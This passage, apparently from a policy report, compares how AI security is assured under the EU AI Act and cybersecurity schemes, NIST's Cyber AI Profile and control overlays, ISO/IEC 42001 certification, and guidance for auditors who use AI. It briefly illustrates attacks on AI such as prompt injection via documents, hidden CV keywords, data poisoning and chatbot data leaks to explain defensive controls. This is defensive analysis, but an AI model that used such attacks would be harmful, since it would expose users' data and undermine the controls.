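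Delays to the standards matter most in the second row. A company that sells face recognition may assess itself only if it has applied the harmonised standards. On the most natural reading, a missing cybersecurity standard would require it to use a notified body, even if all the other standards were ready. Where a product law lets manufacturers avoid an outside assessment by following standards, the Act explicitly allows this only if cited standards or common specifications cover every requirement, including Article 15.

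Notified bodies must also be ready. The Omnibus cites delays in setting up national assessment systems as well as late standards. It lets bodies that already assess products such as medical devices also assess the AI inside them if they have passed certain competence checks, and it gives them until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act. One recital describes this temporary power as lasting 18 months, which, read literally, would end it six months before the requirements for these products begin. However, the article itself sets only a deadline for applications.

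Each state has a notifying authority that designates its notified bodies, and the state may have its national accreditation body assess the applicants. An applicant can submit an accreditation certificate as proof of competence, or other documents if it has none. The European Commission's *Article 32* page adds that an assessor that meets the relevant cited standards is presumed to satisfy the Act's requirements for notified bodies. The Act therefore extends the existing system of certifiers and accreditors, but doesn't require applicants to be accredited.

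A new list of codes shows what each notified body is competent to assess. An assessor of a system that identifies people by their faces in a stadium would need the code for remote biometric identification and probably the one for AI that processes images and video. Generative AI has its own code, and agents come under "emerging" technologies. The codes would make it somewhat clearer to buyers what a firm's accreditation covers. But none of them is specific to security, so a notified body with the right codes might know a great deal about face recognition but have little experience of attacking such systems.

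The procedure is slightly different when a company builds a biometric system on its own general-purpose model. If the system needs an outside assessment, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for that assessment. The Commission must entrust the work to a notified body, and the provider pays for it.

### Certificates under other EU cybersecurity laws

A provider can also satisfy Article 15 with a certificate issued under the *Cybersecurity Act* (2019), which created a framework for certifying the security of technology across the EU. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, prepares a scheme for a type of product or service at the Commission's request, and the Commission adopts it. Certifiers must be accredited by a national accreditation body, so this route is closer to the formal chain than the AI Act's own.

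According to the European Commission's *Article 42* page, a high-risk AI system with such a certificate is presumed to conform with Article 15 if the Official Journal has published a reference to the scheme. Again, the presumption applies only to the requirements the certificate covers. The first EU scheme adapts the Common Criteria, the evaluation method that penetration testers found slow and demanding. A certificate under it might show that the hardware holding the loan-scoring model's encryption keys is secure, but it would not show that the training data is clean. No EU scheme designed for AI systems appears to be in force, so for now this second route can cover only some of Article 15's requirements.

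The Omnibus made another route to compliance more visible. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements, which include most software and connected devices. A high-risk AI system that falls under that law and meets the conditions in its Article 12 counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, so the manufacturer does not have to prove the same thing twice. This route could also fill the gap that prEN 18282 leaves for ordinary software, although the manufacturer's declaration still has to cover the AI-specific threats.

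### Certifying security services

Article 15 has little to do with how a security firm uses AI in its own work. An AI agent for security testing isn't usually a high-risk use, and a recital of the AI Act excludes tools used solely for cybersecurity from the safety components of critical infrastructure. If the EU does regulate security firms' use of AI, it is more likely to do so through certification of their services.

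The legal basis is an amendment, in force since February 2025, that extended the Cybersecurity Act from information technology products, services and processes to managed security services, which firms carry out for clients. The recitals, as reproduced by EU Monitor, give incident handling, penetration testing, security audits and consulting as examples. According to ENISA's *EUMSS call for comments* (2026), the Commission asked for a scheme on 25 April 2025 and ENISA published a first draft on 24 July 2026. The consultation on ENISA's *Draft candidate EUMSS Scheme v1.1 for Public Review* (2026) closed on 13 September.

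ENISA's *Have your say on the certification of EU Managed Security Services* describes a scheme with two layers. The first is a common baseline that every certified provider must meet, whichever assurance level it applies for (basic, substantial or high). The second adds requirements for a particular service. So far ENISA has written these only for incident response, so a penetration testing firm can't yet use the scheme for its main business, even though the law allows penetration testing to be certified.

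Certification will be voluntary for most firms, but members of the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of private companies that help with major incidents, will have to obtain a certificate within two years of the scheme's start. As with CBEST, firms would need an otherwise voluntary approval to get the work.

The baseline covers five areas: secure design, the move to live operation, availability, daily management of the service, and continuous improvement. None of them is specific to AI. An assessor could perhaps examine a provider's AI tools under secure design, as with any other software. But an incident response firm may use AI to decide which alerts matter or which machines to disconnect, and a general rule on design wouldn't specify how many of those decisions a person has to approve.

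CREST published its first AI rules for security firms four days after ENISA's draft appeared, and it also plans an extension for incident response. If CREST finishes first, ENISA could borrow from its work, which would spare firms with both British and European clients from having to follow two sets of rules. The layered design makes later additions fairly easy. The framework may change in the meantime, since the European Commission (2026) has proposed revising the Cybersecurity Act. The proposal's explanatory memorandum notes that AI is reshaping both defence and attack, which gives ENISA a good reason to address providers' use of AI before the scheme becomes final.

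## The NIST profile and control overlays in the United States

The EU has a legal duty but no finished standard to go with it. In the United States, NIST is writing voluntary guidance on AI security. Under older rules, federal agencies can make this guidance binding on their own systems and suppliers. NIST's Cyber AI Profile lists results that an organisation should aim for, and a set of control overlays will describe measures that help achieve them. Both were still early drafts in December 2026.

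### Outcomes and controls

The Profile applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide to managing security risk, to AI. Version 2.0 of the Framework sorts security work into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Under these it lists 106 outcomes, such as managing the identities of everyone and everything that logs in, and organisations choose how to achieve them. The Profile is a "community profile", NIST's term for an application of the Framework to a shared interest. NIST has written others for manufacturing, finance and telecommunications.

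Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, divide the subject into three areas.

- Secure covers the protection of AI systems, including their data and supply chains.
- Defend covers the use of AI in an organisation's own defence, for example to sort security alerts, and the risks of relying on it.
- Thwart covers preparation for attackers who use AI.

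ETSI's standard and Article 15 of the AI Act deal only with the first area. The second area overlaps with CREST's rules on AI in security services, but the Profile is for any organisation, not only firms that sell such services. The draft deliberately leaves "AI" undefined, and its examples include search engines and expert systems as well as language models.

The overlays are based on a different document, SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of over a thousand security and privacy controls. A control is a specific measure, such as limiting each account to the access it needs. A companion document, SP 800-53B, sets out three baselines, which are selections of controls for systems whose failure would do low, moderate or high damage. An overlay adapts such a selection to one kind of system. According to the slides for NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026), an overlay can add, modify or remove controls,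 and anyone may write one. Overlays already exist for industrial equipment and high-performance computing.

### One outcome in three areas

Suppose a federal agency uses AI to screen job applications. Outcome PR.AA-01 in the Framework is that the organisation manages the identities and credentials of authorised users, services and hardware. The slides for NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) show how this outcome would appear under the draft's rating scheme. The last column is an illustration.

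| Area | Priority | NIST's sample advice | At the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 1 | AI systems may need identities of their own, so that the organisation can trace what they do | The screening tool uses its own account, so the log shows whether the tool or a recruiter rejected an applicant |
| Defend | 2 | AI can flag unusual logins that fixed rules might miss, and AI defence agents need traceable identities too | A monitoring tool notices the screening tool's account opening payroll files at 3 a.m. |
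| Thwart | 1 | Standard practices apply, but AI makes it easier for attackers to get credentials | A criminal imitates a manager's voice and asks the help desk to reset a password |

A rating of 1 means high priority, to be addressed immediately if resources allow. A rating of 2 means moderate priority, to be addressed after the high priorities. The third level is called "foundational", and NIST warns that this doesn't mean low priority.

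The third row has the top rating even though it adds no new requirement, because AI can make an old defence more urgent without changing how it works. The agency's help desk should always have checked who was calling, and it now has to expect convincing fakes.

### Should NIST rank the outcomes?

NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the draft, and many readers found the ratings unclear. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), which participants read before the April session, sets out four options: refine the three levels, add a fourth level, rate how far AI changes each outcome, or drop the ratings, which was the option NIST preferred.

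Its reasons are sensible. A hospital and a shop have different priorities. Ratings could conflict with those in another profile the same organisation follows, and they might go out of date quickly. A security team could also struggle to get money for work it considers critical if NIST had given that work the lowest rating.

However, people had asked for prioritisation. In January, NIST's list of gaps reported by the security community began with heads of security who were already very busy and "could benefit from prioritization". With 106 outcomes and three areas, the Profile could have up to 318 entries. A large bank can prioritise them itself, but a small company may just start at the top of the list. The draft already allowed organisations to change the ratings, which answers much of the objection about different sectors.

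Rating how much AI changes each outcome would be a good compromise, because an experienced security team could see where to look first. The ratings would need care, though. NIST's sample slide for this option labels the change "minimal" for Secure, where AI systems may need new accounts, and "substantial" for Thwart, where standard practices apply. These labels look reversed, though they may only be placeholders.

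NIST also proposed replacing the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply", which the draft uses where AI raises no new considerations. For example, encrypting a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) is no different from encrypting other stored data. Commenters found the phrase ambiguous, partly because organisations differ on what is standard. NIST's preferred replacement is "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified."

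The new phrase is clearer, but NIST's preferred definition of it goes too far by adding that the activities of the organisation's existing security programme "are sufficient for AI systems". Even where NIST found no special consideration, a particular programme may not cover the AI. The agency might encrypt everything on its list of important data but have left the screening model off the list. The essay includes another definition that would be safer, under which organisations make sure that their safeguards also reach AI components and the systems connected to them.

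### Five planned overlays

The overlay project began with feedback from the first Profile workshop, according to NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*. NIST assumes that the controls for AI will "largely be similar to those required for any type of software", so the overlays should mostly explain how to apply familiar measures. It plans an introductory volume, IR 8605, and four more covering five use cases.

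| Case | Planned volume | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting and using generative AI, such as assistants | IR 8605B | A broadband company's support chatbot |
| Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | IR 8605A | The agency's screening tool |
| Using a single AI agent | IR 8605D | An agent that books travel for staff |
| Using several AI agents together | IR 8605D | Agents that sort, investigate and respond to security alerts |
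| Security controls for AI developers | IR 8605C | The company that trains the chatbot's model |

Only the predictive case has a draft so far, a 12-page annotated outline that NIST (2026) prepared for the January workshop. The outline covers two uses, predicting when equipment will fail and screening job applicants. NIST matches known attacks on AI with controls in the catalogue, identifies the controls that organisations should already have, and then adapts the selection to each use.

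The outline describes 11 controls and lists 48 more that may be added. Six of the 11 aren't in the moderate baseline, so they would be new to many organisations. One of them is meant to prevent attackers from extracting information about the model and its training data.

### Least privilege for a screening tool

One of the 11 controls is AC-06, least privilege. In SP 800-53, it already requires an organisation to give users, and software acting for them, only the access they need for their tasks. The outline adapts it as follows:

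| Field in the outline | Entry for AC-06 |
|---|---|
| In the moderate baseline? | Yes |
| Phase of the AI's life | Continuous |
| Assumption | The organisation may manage access to the AI through its existing identity system |
| Change to the requirement | None |
| Addition to the explanation | Apply least privilege to models, services and AI agents as well as people. Consider a separate identity for each training pipeline, each service that runs the model and each monitoring agent, and limit service accounts to specific data, model files and computing resources |
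| Related attacks | Two kinds of poisoning |

The agency's tool might have three parts: a training job that produces a new model from past applications, a scoring service that applies the model to each CV, and a monitor that tracks the scores. The scoring service is the most exposed, because it opens files from the public. If all three parts share an account, an attacker who takes over the scoring service can also rewrite the training data so that next month's model favours certain applicants. With separate accounts, the attacker could still read CVs and perhaps alter scores, but couldn't change the training data.

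The control wouldn't stop an applicant from hiding flattering keywords in white text on a white page, because anyone is allowed to submit a CV. Input validation, one of the 48 other controls, might catch some of this hidden text, but NIST hasn't yet written the advice for it.

None of the 11 worked examples changes the wording of a requirement. Ten only add to the explanation, which helps people apply a control but doesn't impose new duties. The added explanation only asks organisations to "consider" separate identities. An assessor who knows AI would probably still ask about a shared account, since the original requirement supports the question, but an inexperienced assessor could check only the human users' accounts.

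The eleventh example, RA-05, also fills in a value that SP 800-53 leaves to organisations, in this case how often they must scan for vulnerabilities. The outline suggests scanning when the system goes live, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals based on risk, which the organisation still has to set. Requiring a scan after significant changes is useful because an assessor can compare the date of a model update with the date of the next scan.

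### Gaps between the two projects

In principle, an organisation could start from an outcome in the Profile, follow its references to controls in SP 800-53, and then use an overlay to adapt them. NIST's April example lists 14 controls for PR.AA-01, the outcome on identities. But none of them appears in the predictive AI outline, either among the worked examples or among the 48 other controls.

NIST says the outline is incomplete, and it assumes that organisations already have the moderate baseline, which contains most of the 14 controls. But IA-09, which covers how software services prove their identity to each other, isn't in any of the three baselines. The agency would need that control if its scoring service has to prove its identity to a database. NIST should add IA-09 to the overlay or explain why AC-06 is enough.

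The baseline assumption also limits who can use the overlays. The moderate baseline has almost 300 controls and enhancements, and few small companies will have implemented all of them. NIST asked for alternatives in January. By April it had dropped the moderate baseline requirement from its slides and instead assumed that an organisation had a security programme and knew the catalogue, which would suit private companies better. But an overlay may then leave out a basic control because NIST expects the organisation to have it already.

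### Shared names for attacks

On 9 November 2026, NIST published a draft classification of attacks on AI, updating its 2025 edition. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

The fake support ticket from the online shop shows why these distinctions matter. The fraudster wants a refund and attacks an assistant that is already in use. He can add text to the documents the assistant searches, and he needs no knowledge of the model. Someone who slips false records into a model's training data attacks at an earlier stage. The draft European standard, prEN 18282, classifies both attacks as data poisoning, so a tester who reports "data poisoning" could leave the client unsure whether to clean up a document store or retrain a model.

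The outline for predictive AI labels each control with attack codes from the 2025 edition. If testers used the same codes, a client could match each finding to the relevant controls. A test report should name the edition it uses, in case NIST changes the codes.

The new draft focuses on attacks on AI agents and indexes them separately, according to a bulletin from NIST (2026). It should therefore help with the agent overlay, which is last in NIST's planned order. Comments are open until 18 December. Testers first need common names for attacks so that they agree on what they are counting, but these names won't settle how often an attack must succeed before it counts as a finding.

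### Who shapes the drafts

Nine employees of NIST and MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, wrote the Profile draft. NIST also gets advice from a "community of interest" that anyone can ask to join. ClearanceJobs' *NIST Releases New AI Cybersecurity Framework and Its Just the Beginning* (2025) reports that, according to NIST, more than 6,500 members of this community contributed. Many of them may have done little more than sign up, but the draft still received 1,400 comments, which is a lot for a preliminary draft.

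NIST also holds workshops and online sessions, and discusses the overlays with participants on Slack. At the January workshop, anyone could watch the morning presentations online, but only in-person attendees could join the afternoon discussions.

NIST's slides for that workshop summarised the comments it had received so far. On securing AI, commenters wanted more on testing, audit trails, and systems in which several agents work together or use outside tools. On defence, they saw opportunities for faster responses. On attacks, they wanted the Profile to address deepfakes directly and cover attackers who quickly exploit new flaws. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) adds that participants discussed how to keep the Profile stable over time and the need for consistent terms.

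The April session dealt with the ratings and the phrase about standard practices. Commenters on the phrase had also suggested agreeing on minimum standards for areas such as agents' privileges, monitoring data and incident recovery tests. An assessor could check such standards fairly easily, but every option in NIST's essay on this point concerns only the phrase's wording or definition. Two sessions in May covered agents and the format of the Profile.

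NIST is more open about its reasoning than CREST is. It summarises the comments, publishes the options and explains its preference, so critics can challenge its reasons. NIST also sells no testing services. However, as at CREST, firms with services to sell have more reason to take part than small companies do.

### Progress on the drafts and a new name

NIST has missed its target dates for the overlays but has until the end of 2026 to meet its target for the Profile's next version, the initial public draft. In mid-November, the project page, NIST's *Cyber AI Profile*, still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments" and showed no newer draft. After the initial public draft, NIST plans another workshop and possibly a second public draft, so a final Profile is probably many months away.

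NIST first aimed to publish a public draft of the overlays early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. In its January outline, it moved the target to between April and June 2026. On 2 December, the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed the January outline as the latest draft. NIST doesn't appear to have explained the delay. The outline schedules the complete series for 2027, "pending available resources".

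*NIST Releases Draft AI Guide for CSF Analysis* (Vance, 2026) describes a draft guide from August that shows how to use generative AI to analyse an organisation's security against the Framework. The guide is separate from both the Profile and the control overlays, though it is easy to mistake for a new version of the Profile.

On 20 October, NIST renamed its Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) as Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). It did so to comply with the White House's executive order of 29 September, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". NIST did not change earlier documents, so the COSIS project page links to an outline that still uses the name COSAiS.

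The change doesn't affect what the overlays cover. But "superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than any person. A supplier of simple screening software could reasonably conclude that rules for "Super Intelligence Systems" don't apply to its product. Contracts should cite the document numbers, which are less likely to mislead.

### How voluntary guidance becomes binding

Private companies can ignore both projects, but federal agencies have less choice about the underlying controls. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 requires agencies to follow NIST's mandatory standards, and one of these, FIPS 200, requires them to select controls from SP 800-53. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies are run, also requires a senior official to authorise each system before it is used. National security systems have separate rules.

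For the agency's screening tool, the process would go roughly like this.

1. The agency decides how much harm a failure could do. Suppose it settles on moderate.
2. Its security staff take the moderate baseline and adapt it. At this step they could add the predictive AI overlay.
3. The project team puts the controls in place and describes them in a security plan.
4. An assessor examines documents, interviews staff and tests the system, using procedures from another NIST publication, SP 800-53A.
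5. The responsible official reads the results and decides whether the agency can accept the remaining risk.
6. If the official signs, the tool can go live, and the agency continues to monitor it.

The overlay becomes binding at the second step, when the agency adopts it. The assessor then checks the overlay's controls like any others, and the official can refuse to authorise a tool that lacks them.

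Publication alone probably won't make the overlays mandatory. NIST plans to issue them as interagency reports, and it said in older editions of SP 800-53 that such reports are mandatory only when OMB specifies them. OMB could order agencies to use the overlays, or NIST could move the most important additions into the SP 800-53 catalogue. At the January workshop, NIST asked participants whether risks that the catalogue doesn't cover well belong in an overlay, in the catalogue or in a companion document, a choice that will affect how much force the advice has.

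Suppliers come under similar rules if they run the tool in their own cloud. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) lets agencies reuse one security review of a cloud service. On its traditional route, the supplier implements FedRAMP's version of an SP 800-53 baseline and an independent assessor tests the result. The assessor must be accredited against ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies, so this route resembles the formal chain of standards, assessors and accreditors. A supplier that misreports its controls also risks legal action for making false statements to the government.

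The overlays would bind cloud suppliers in general only if FedRAMP added them to its requirements, though a single agency could require them in a contract. In 2025 FedRAMP began building a faster authorization route, called 20x, that relies more on automated evidence of security and less on long descriptions of controls. If most suppliers take that route, detailed overlays may matter less for cloud services than for systems that agencies run themselves.

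### Why NIST issues no certificates

NIST doesn't certify anyone against the Framework, and neither project includes plans for a certificate. This is partly because authorisation is a decision about risk to a particular agency. The same screening tool might be acceptable for choosing summer volunteers but too risky for choosing intelligence analysts. Only the agency knows how it will use the tool, and it will have to deal with the consequences.

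A certificate would also need a fixed pass mark, which neither project sets. The Profile leaves organisations to set their own priorities, and NIST invites users of the overlays to use "as many – or as few" suggestions as apply to them. As with the ETSI standard, two companies could follow the guidance in good faith and have very different protection.

NIST does check products in other fields. It works with its Canadian counterpart to validate cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt data, after accredited laboratories have tested them. The laboratories can compare a module's output with a known correct answer, but no such answer exists for whether a screening tool has only the access it needs.

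NIST also tests AI models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By January 2026 the centre had completed 14 voluntary national security tests of models before their release and had reported vulnerabilities to three leading AI companies, which fixed all of them. However, this work covers models from a few large developers, and a good result wouldn't show that the agency had set up its screening tool safely.

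A supplier that advertised its AI as "NIST-certified" under either project in December 2026 would therefore be wrong. It could truthfully say that it had compared its controls with the January outline, and a buyer should then ask to see the comparison.

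## National accreditation bodies: certificates for AI management and auditors who use AI

National accreditation bodies already oversee one certificate for AI, although NIST issues none. A company can hire an accredited certifier to audit it against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. Accreditation bodies have also published guidance for certifiers and laboratories that use AI in their own assessments.

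### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023 for organisations of any size that provide or use AI-based products or services. India adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). The European edition of ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023) is also unchanged. CEN approved it in March 2026 and gave national bodies until September to adopt it. Adoption doesn't by itself help a company comply with the AI Act. The European Commission asked for a separate quality management standard for the Act.

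To get a certificate, the broadband company with the support chatbot must write an AI policy, name the people responsible, and decide what level of risk it will accept. It then assesses the risks, chooses controls to deal with them, and compares its choice with a list of 38 controls in an annex. It can leave out some of the 38 and add its own, but it must give its reasons in a document called the statement of applicability. It must also assess what the chatbot could do to individuals and society, including the customer whose bill leaks, as well as its own losses. After that, it audits itself at planned intervals, reports the results to management, and corrects what went wrong.

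By a simple count, 25 of the 38 controls call for the organisation to document something, such as where its data came from or how it plans to deploy a system. None of the 38 deals only with security. The standard's guidance on the controls lists attacks on AI: data poisoning, model stealing (copying a model) and model inversion (working out training data from a model's answers). The list is open-ended but doesn't mention prompt injection, which is probably the chatbot's biggest risk. The company has to consider this guidance but doesn't have to explain in the statement of applicability why it didn't follow it.

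### From the company to the accreditation body

Certifiers must meet ISO/IEC 17021-1 and, for AI management systems, the additional rules in ISO/IEC 42006. ISO/IEC 42006 was published in July 2025 as ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025). Under the two standards, the broadband company would get its certificate roughly as follows.

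1. The company applies to a certifier and proposes a scope. It might include the chatbot and leave out the AI tool that sorts job applications.
2. The certifier chooses auditors and asks whether the company wants to withhold any records, source code or data as confidential. If the auditors can't do their job without them, the audit can't take place until the two sides agree on access.
3. In stage 1, the auditors study the design of the management system, including the policy, the risk assessment and the statement of applicability.
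4. In stage 2, they check whether the company follows its own policies. They interview staff, watch them work and examine a sample of records.
5. Someone who didn't take part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate. The company must first correct any major failing, and if the certifier can't confirm the correction within six months, it has to repeat stage 2.
6. The certificate identifies the version of the statement of applicability that the auditors used. The certifier returns for a smaller audit in each of the next two years and a full one in the third.
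7. Separately, a national accreditation body assesses the certifier, and it can use ISO/IEC 42006 as its criteria.

ISO/IEC 42006 also tries to stop certifiers from assessing their own advice. A certifier may not sell a certification client consulting on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. It may not carry out the client's internal audits either, even if it calls them inspections. It also may not outsource the certification audit to another organisation.

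### What India's accreditation body asks about auditors

India's National Accreditation Board for Certification Bodies (NABCB) assesses certifiers with a form called the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*. The form sets out the clauses of ISO/IEC 17021-1, with those of ISO/IEC 42006 inserted in red. Beside each clause, the certifier writes which of its own documents meets the requirement. NABCB's assessors then mark "yes" or "no" and add comments.

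The most specific questions concern the auditors' competence. The certifier must have a selection process that ensures each auditor meets these criteria.

| Subject | Minimum for each auditor |
|---|---|
| Education | University level, or equivalent professional training |
| Work experience | Four years full-time in information technology or data protection, and one year related to AI systems |
| Training | 24 hours, covering audits of AI management systems and how to manage an audit |
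| Auditing experience | Ten audit days or three management system audits in the past five years, under a more experienced auditor |
| Current knowledge | Continuing professional development and audits |

A team leader must have taken a fuller part in at least three audits, normally under someone who has conducted three or more audits against ISO/IEC 42001. Because few people had done so in 2025, experience of ISO/IEC 27001 audits can count instead for up to two years after the year of publication, until the end of 2027. The scheme could hardly have started without this exception, but a company that hires a certifier in 2026 may get a team leader whose auditing experience is all in general information security.

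The criteria cover little about attacks. The year of AI work could consist of writing policies, and the team needs knowledge of information and data security only "if applicable". No one on the team needs to have tried a prompt injection. This would be a serious gap in a standard for testers, but it matters less here because these auditors assess management. *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* (2025), from the accountancy body ICAEW, quotes its head of tech policy, Esther Mallowah, warning that people sometimes assume ISO/IEC 42006 covers all AI audits, when it covers only audits against ISO/IEC 42001.

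A certifier could also complete NABCB's form well and still audit badly, because the form is a review of documents. Accreditation bodies therefore also watch certifiers at work, and the form lists the accreditation bodies' staff among the observers a client may meet during an audit.

### What the certificate shows about security

Suppose a message typed into the broadband company's chatbot makes it reveal another customer's bill 2% of the time. The auditors would check whether the risk assessment covers such attacks, who is responsible for handling them, and whether the company ran the tests it had planned, but they wouldn't look for the flaw themselves. If the company tested for leaks and management formally accepted a 2% failure rate, the auditors might question the decision, but ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum failure rate.

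The certificate is therefore only weak evidence that the chatbot resists attack, although governance does affect security. A company with a working management system knows which model it runs, keeps logs, and has someone to call when a customer reports a leak. Without those, it might not find out about the 2%.

A company can make the audit more demanding through the objectives it chooses. ISO/IEC 42001 requires it to set objectives for its use of AI, which must be measurable where practicable, and ISO/IEC 42006 requires the auditors to determine whether it has achieved them. The broadband company could set an objective that no release goes live unless 299 independent attempts to extract another customer's bill have all failed. The auditors would then have to examine the results. Since the certificate wouldn't mention the objective, a buyer should ask to see the objectives, the statement of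 applicability and the scope, which might cover only the tool for job applications and not the chatbot.

The certificate must also state that it doesn't authorise the company to label products, processes or services, so the company can't put the certifier's mark on the chatbot. Certifying the chatbot would require a product scheme under ISO/IEC 17065. ISO/IEC allows such a scheme to reuse the results of an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, so its budget could go towards testing the product with attacks.

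### ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 27090

The final annex of ISO/IEC 42001 suggests that a company that wants to manage security as systematically as AI should also implement ISO/IEC 27001. ISO/IEC 42006 lets a certifier combine the audits for the two standards.

| Standard | Subject | Type | Can a company be certified against it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation governs AI, including fairness, safety and security | Requirements for a management system | Yes |
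| ISO/IEC 27001 | How an organisation protects information of every kind | Requirements for a management system | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Attacks on AI systems and defences against them | Guidance | No |

For a buyer who worries mainly about leaks, an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate that covers the chatbot is probably the better of the two. Its auditors would ask who can open customer accounts and how the company controls that access, and such controls limit the damage when a prompt injection succeeds. But ISO/IEC 27001 is also a management standard, and an auditor without AI experience may not consider that the chatbot could misuse its own access.

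ISO/IEC 27090, *Cybersecurity — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems* (2026), was published on 14 October 2026 after about four years in development. According to its scope, it provides information on the consequences of attacks and on how to detect and mitigate them. It is a full International Standard, but that label refers to how ISO and IEC approve a document, and an International Standard can consist of guidance. An offer of "ISO/IEC 27090 certification" should therefore make a buyer suspicious.

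According to *ISO/IEC 27090* on the consultancy site ISO27001security, the standard covers at least a dozen threats, including poisoning, model theft and prompt injection, with about a page on each. One annex maps the attacks to the stages of a system's life and to the assets they endanger. The site's reviewer complains that the standard concentrates on deliberate attacks by outsiders and largely neglects accidents and insiders. A page per attack is too short for a test procedure, so a tester would still need something like OWASP's guides.

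The new standard can nevertheless improve an ISO/IEC 42001 audit. A company may take controls from other sources, so the broadband company could add ISO/IEC 27090's defences against prompt injection to its statement of applicability. The auditors would then have to check them, even though ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't name the attack. Its publication should also help the EU, whose draft standard for Article 15 borrows from an earlier version of ISO/IEC 27090.

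### When the certifier uses AI

Certifiers, like penetration testers, face the temptation to rely on AI tools, which can read a client's policies and logs in minutes and draft the audit report. UKAS addressed this in its June 2025 bulletin, *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies in accredited conformity assessment*, which applies to every organisation that it accredits or that has applied for accreditation, including laboratories and inspectors. In March 2026, UKAS and its German counterpart, DAkkS, added a joint bulletin with the same title.

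UKAS's *Understanding AI in accredited conformity assessment* recommends the June bulletin to quality and technical managers, who have to apply accreditation requirements clause by clause. The joint bulletin is higher-level and is meant for senior leaders and people planning to adopt AI.

UKAS says neither bulletin adds requirements. The ISO/IEC standards for certifiers and laboratories remain authoritative, and the bulletins explain how their clauses apply to AI. The table gives these explanations for certifiers of management systems.

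| Subject | Existing requirement in ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Application to AI in the bulletins |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | The certifier must show that its staff have the knowledge and skills for their tasks | Staff should be able to recognise an unexpected output and judge its significance |
| Confidentiality | The certifier may not disclose information about a client to a third party without written consent, with limited exceptions | Sending client data to an AI provider may breach existing agreements |
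| Impartiality | The certifier must identify threats to its impartiality and deal with them | Over-reliance on AI outputs is a risk to manage, for example through training and human oversight |
| Responsibility for decisions | The certifier keeps responsibility for, and authority over, its decisions | The certifier must not delegate the final decision to AI |

An accredited body must also tell its accreditation body about significant changes to how it works, which include adopting AI, according to the bulletins. Under the joint bulletin, the notice should describe the AI system, where in the assessment the body uses it, and how much the body relies on it. UKAS and DAkkS distinguish between administrative support, decision support and attempts to delegate decisions. Stricter safeguards apply as reliance grows.

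These categories depend more on the task than on the tool. A certifier that uses AI to translate an email about meeting times is using it for administration. If the same tool translates the broadband company's technical documents for the auditors, a mistranslation could change the result, so the certifier has to validate the tool for that purpose.

Decision support is likely to cause the most trouble. Suppose an AI tool reads 5,000 of the chatbot's log entries and flags 40 as possible breaches of policy. An auditor who checks only those 40 won't learn what the tool missed, even though a person still makes the final decision, as the bulletin requires. The auditor should also read a random sample of the other 4,960. UKAS asks for a procedure to monitor whether outputs are valid, which could include such samples. If a tool proves faulty, the certifier should work out which earlier assessments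 it affected and, where necessary, notify clients and recall the work. This could be expensive for a certifier that has used the tool in 80 audits, which is a good reason to test it properly beforehand.

The June bulletin goes slightly beyond the accreditation standards, although UKAS promised that it would add nothing. In it, UKAS says that certifiers and laboratories should assess each AI system's potential effects on individuals, groups and society, including the effects of foreseeable misuse. This closely follows the wording of ISO/IEC 42001, which accredited certifiers don't have to meet. UKAS also says that organisations should publish information on how they use AI and check its outputs. This is more specific than ISO/IEC 17021-1, which already requires certifiers to publish information about their audit processes. Because UKAS writes "should" in both places, an assessor who wanted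 to record a failing would still need to find a clause in the accreditation standard to support it.

### Payment-card assessors

Assessors of payment-card security got similar guidance three months before UKAS's first bulletin. The PCI Security Standards Council, an industry body founded by the large card companies, writes the security rules for businesses that handle card payments and qualifies the assessors who check compliance. In March 2025 it issued *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments*, which has a section headed "AI is a Tool, not an Assessor".

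An assessor may use AI to review documents, prepare working papers, transcribe interviews and suggest wording for the final report. AI should not decide whether a client complies, interpret complex requirements, inspect a site or authorise the release of findings. If the AI makes a mistake, the lead assessor and the assessment company bear the consequences.

The guidelines are more concrete than the UKAS bulletins in several places. Assessors should get the client's consent before using AI tools with its data, and tell the client which tasks the AI will perform. A qualified person who didn't build the tool should check its accuracy. The Council also covers clients that use their own AI to monitor compliance, which will become more common. The assessor can't rely on that AI's assessment of the evidence, and has to draw samples and interview staff independently.

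The Council lets AI suggest wording for the part of the report that gives the client's compliance status, although only the assessor may decide that status. This is risky because an assessor with a deadline could easily accept a draft that already reads "compliant". To counter this, the Council has assessors compare the text with the raw data, which works only if they do it before they come to trust the draft.

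### Interpreting old clauses or adding new ones

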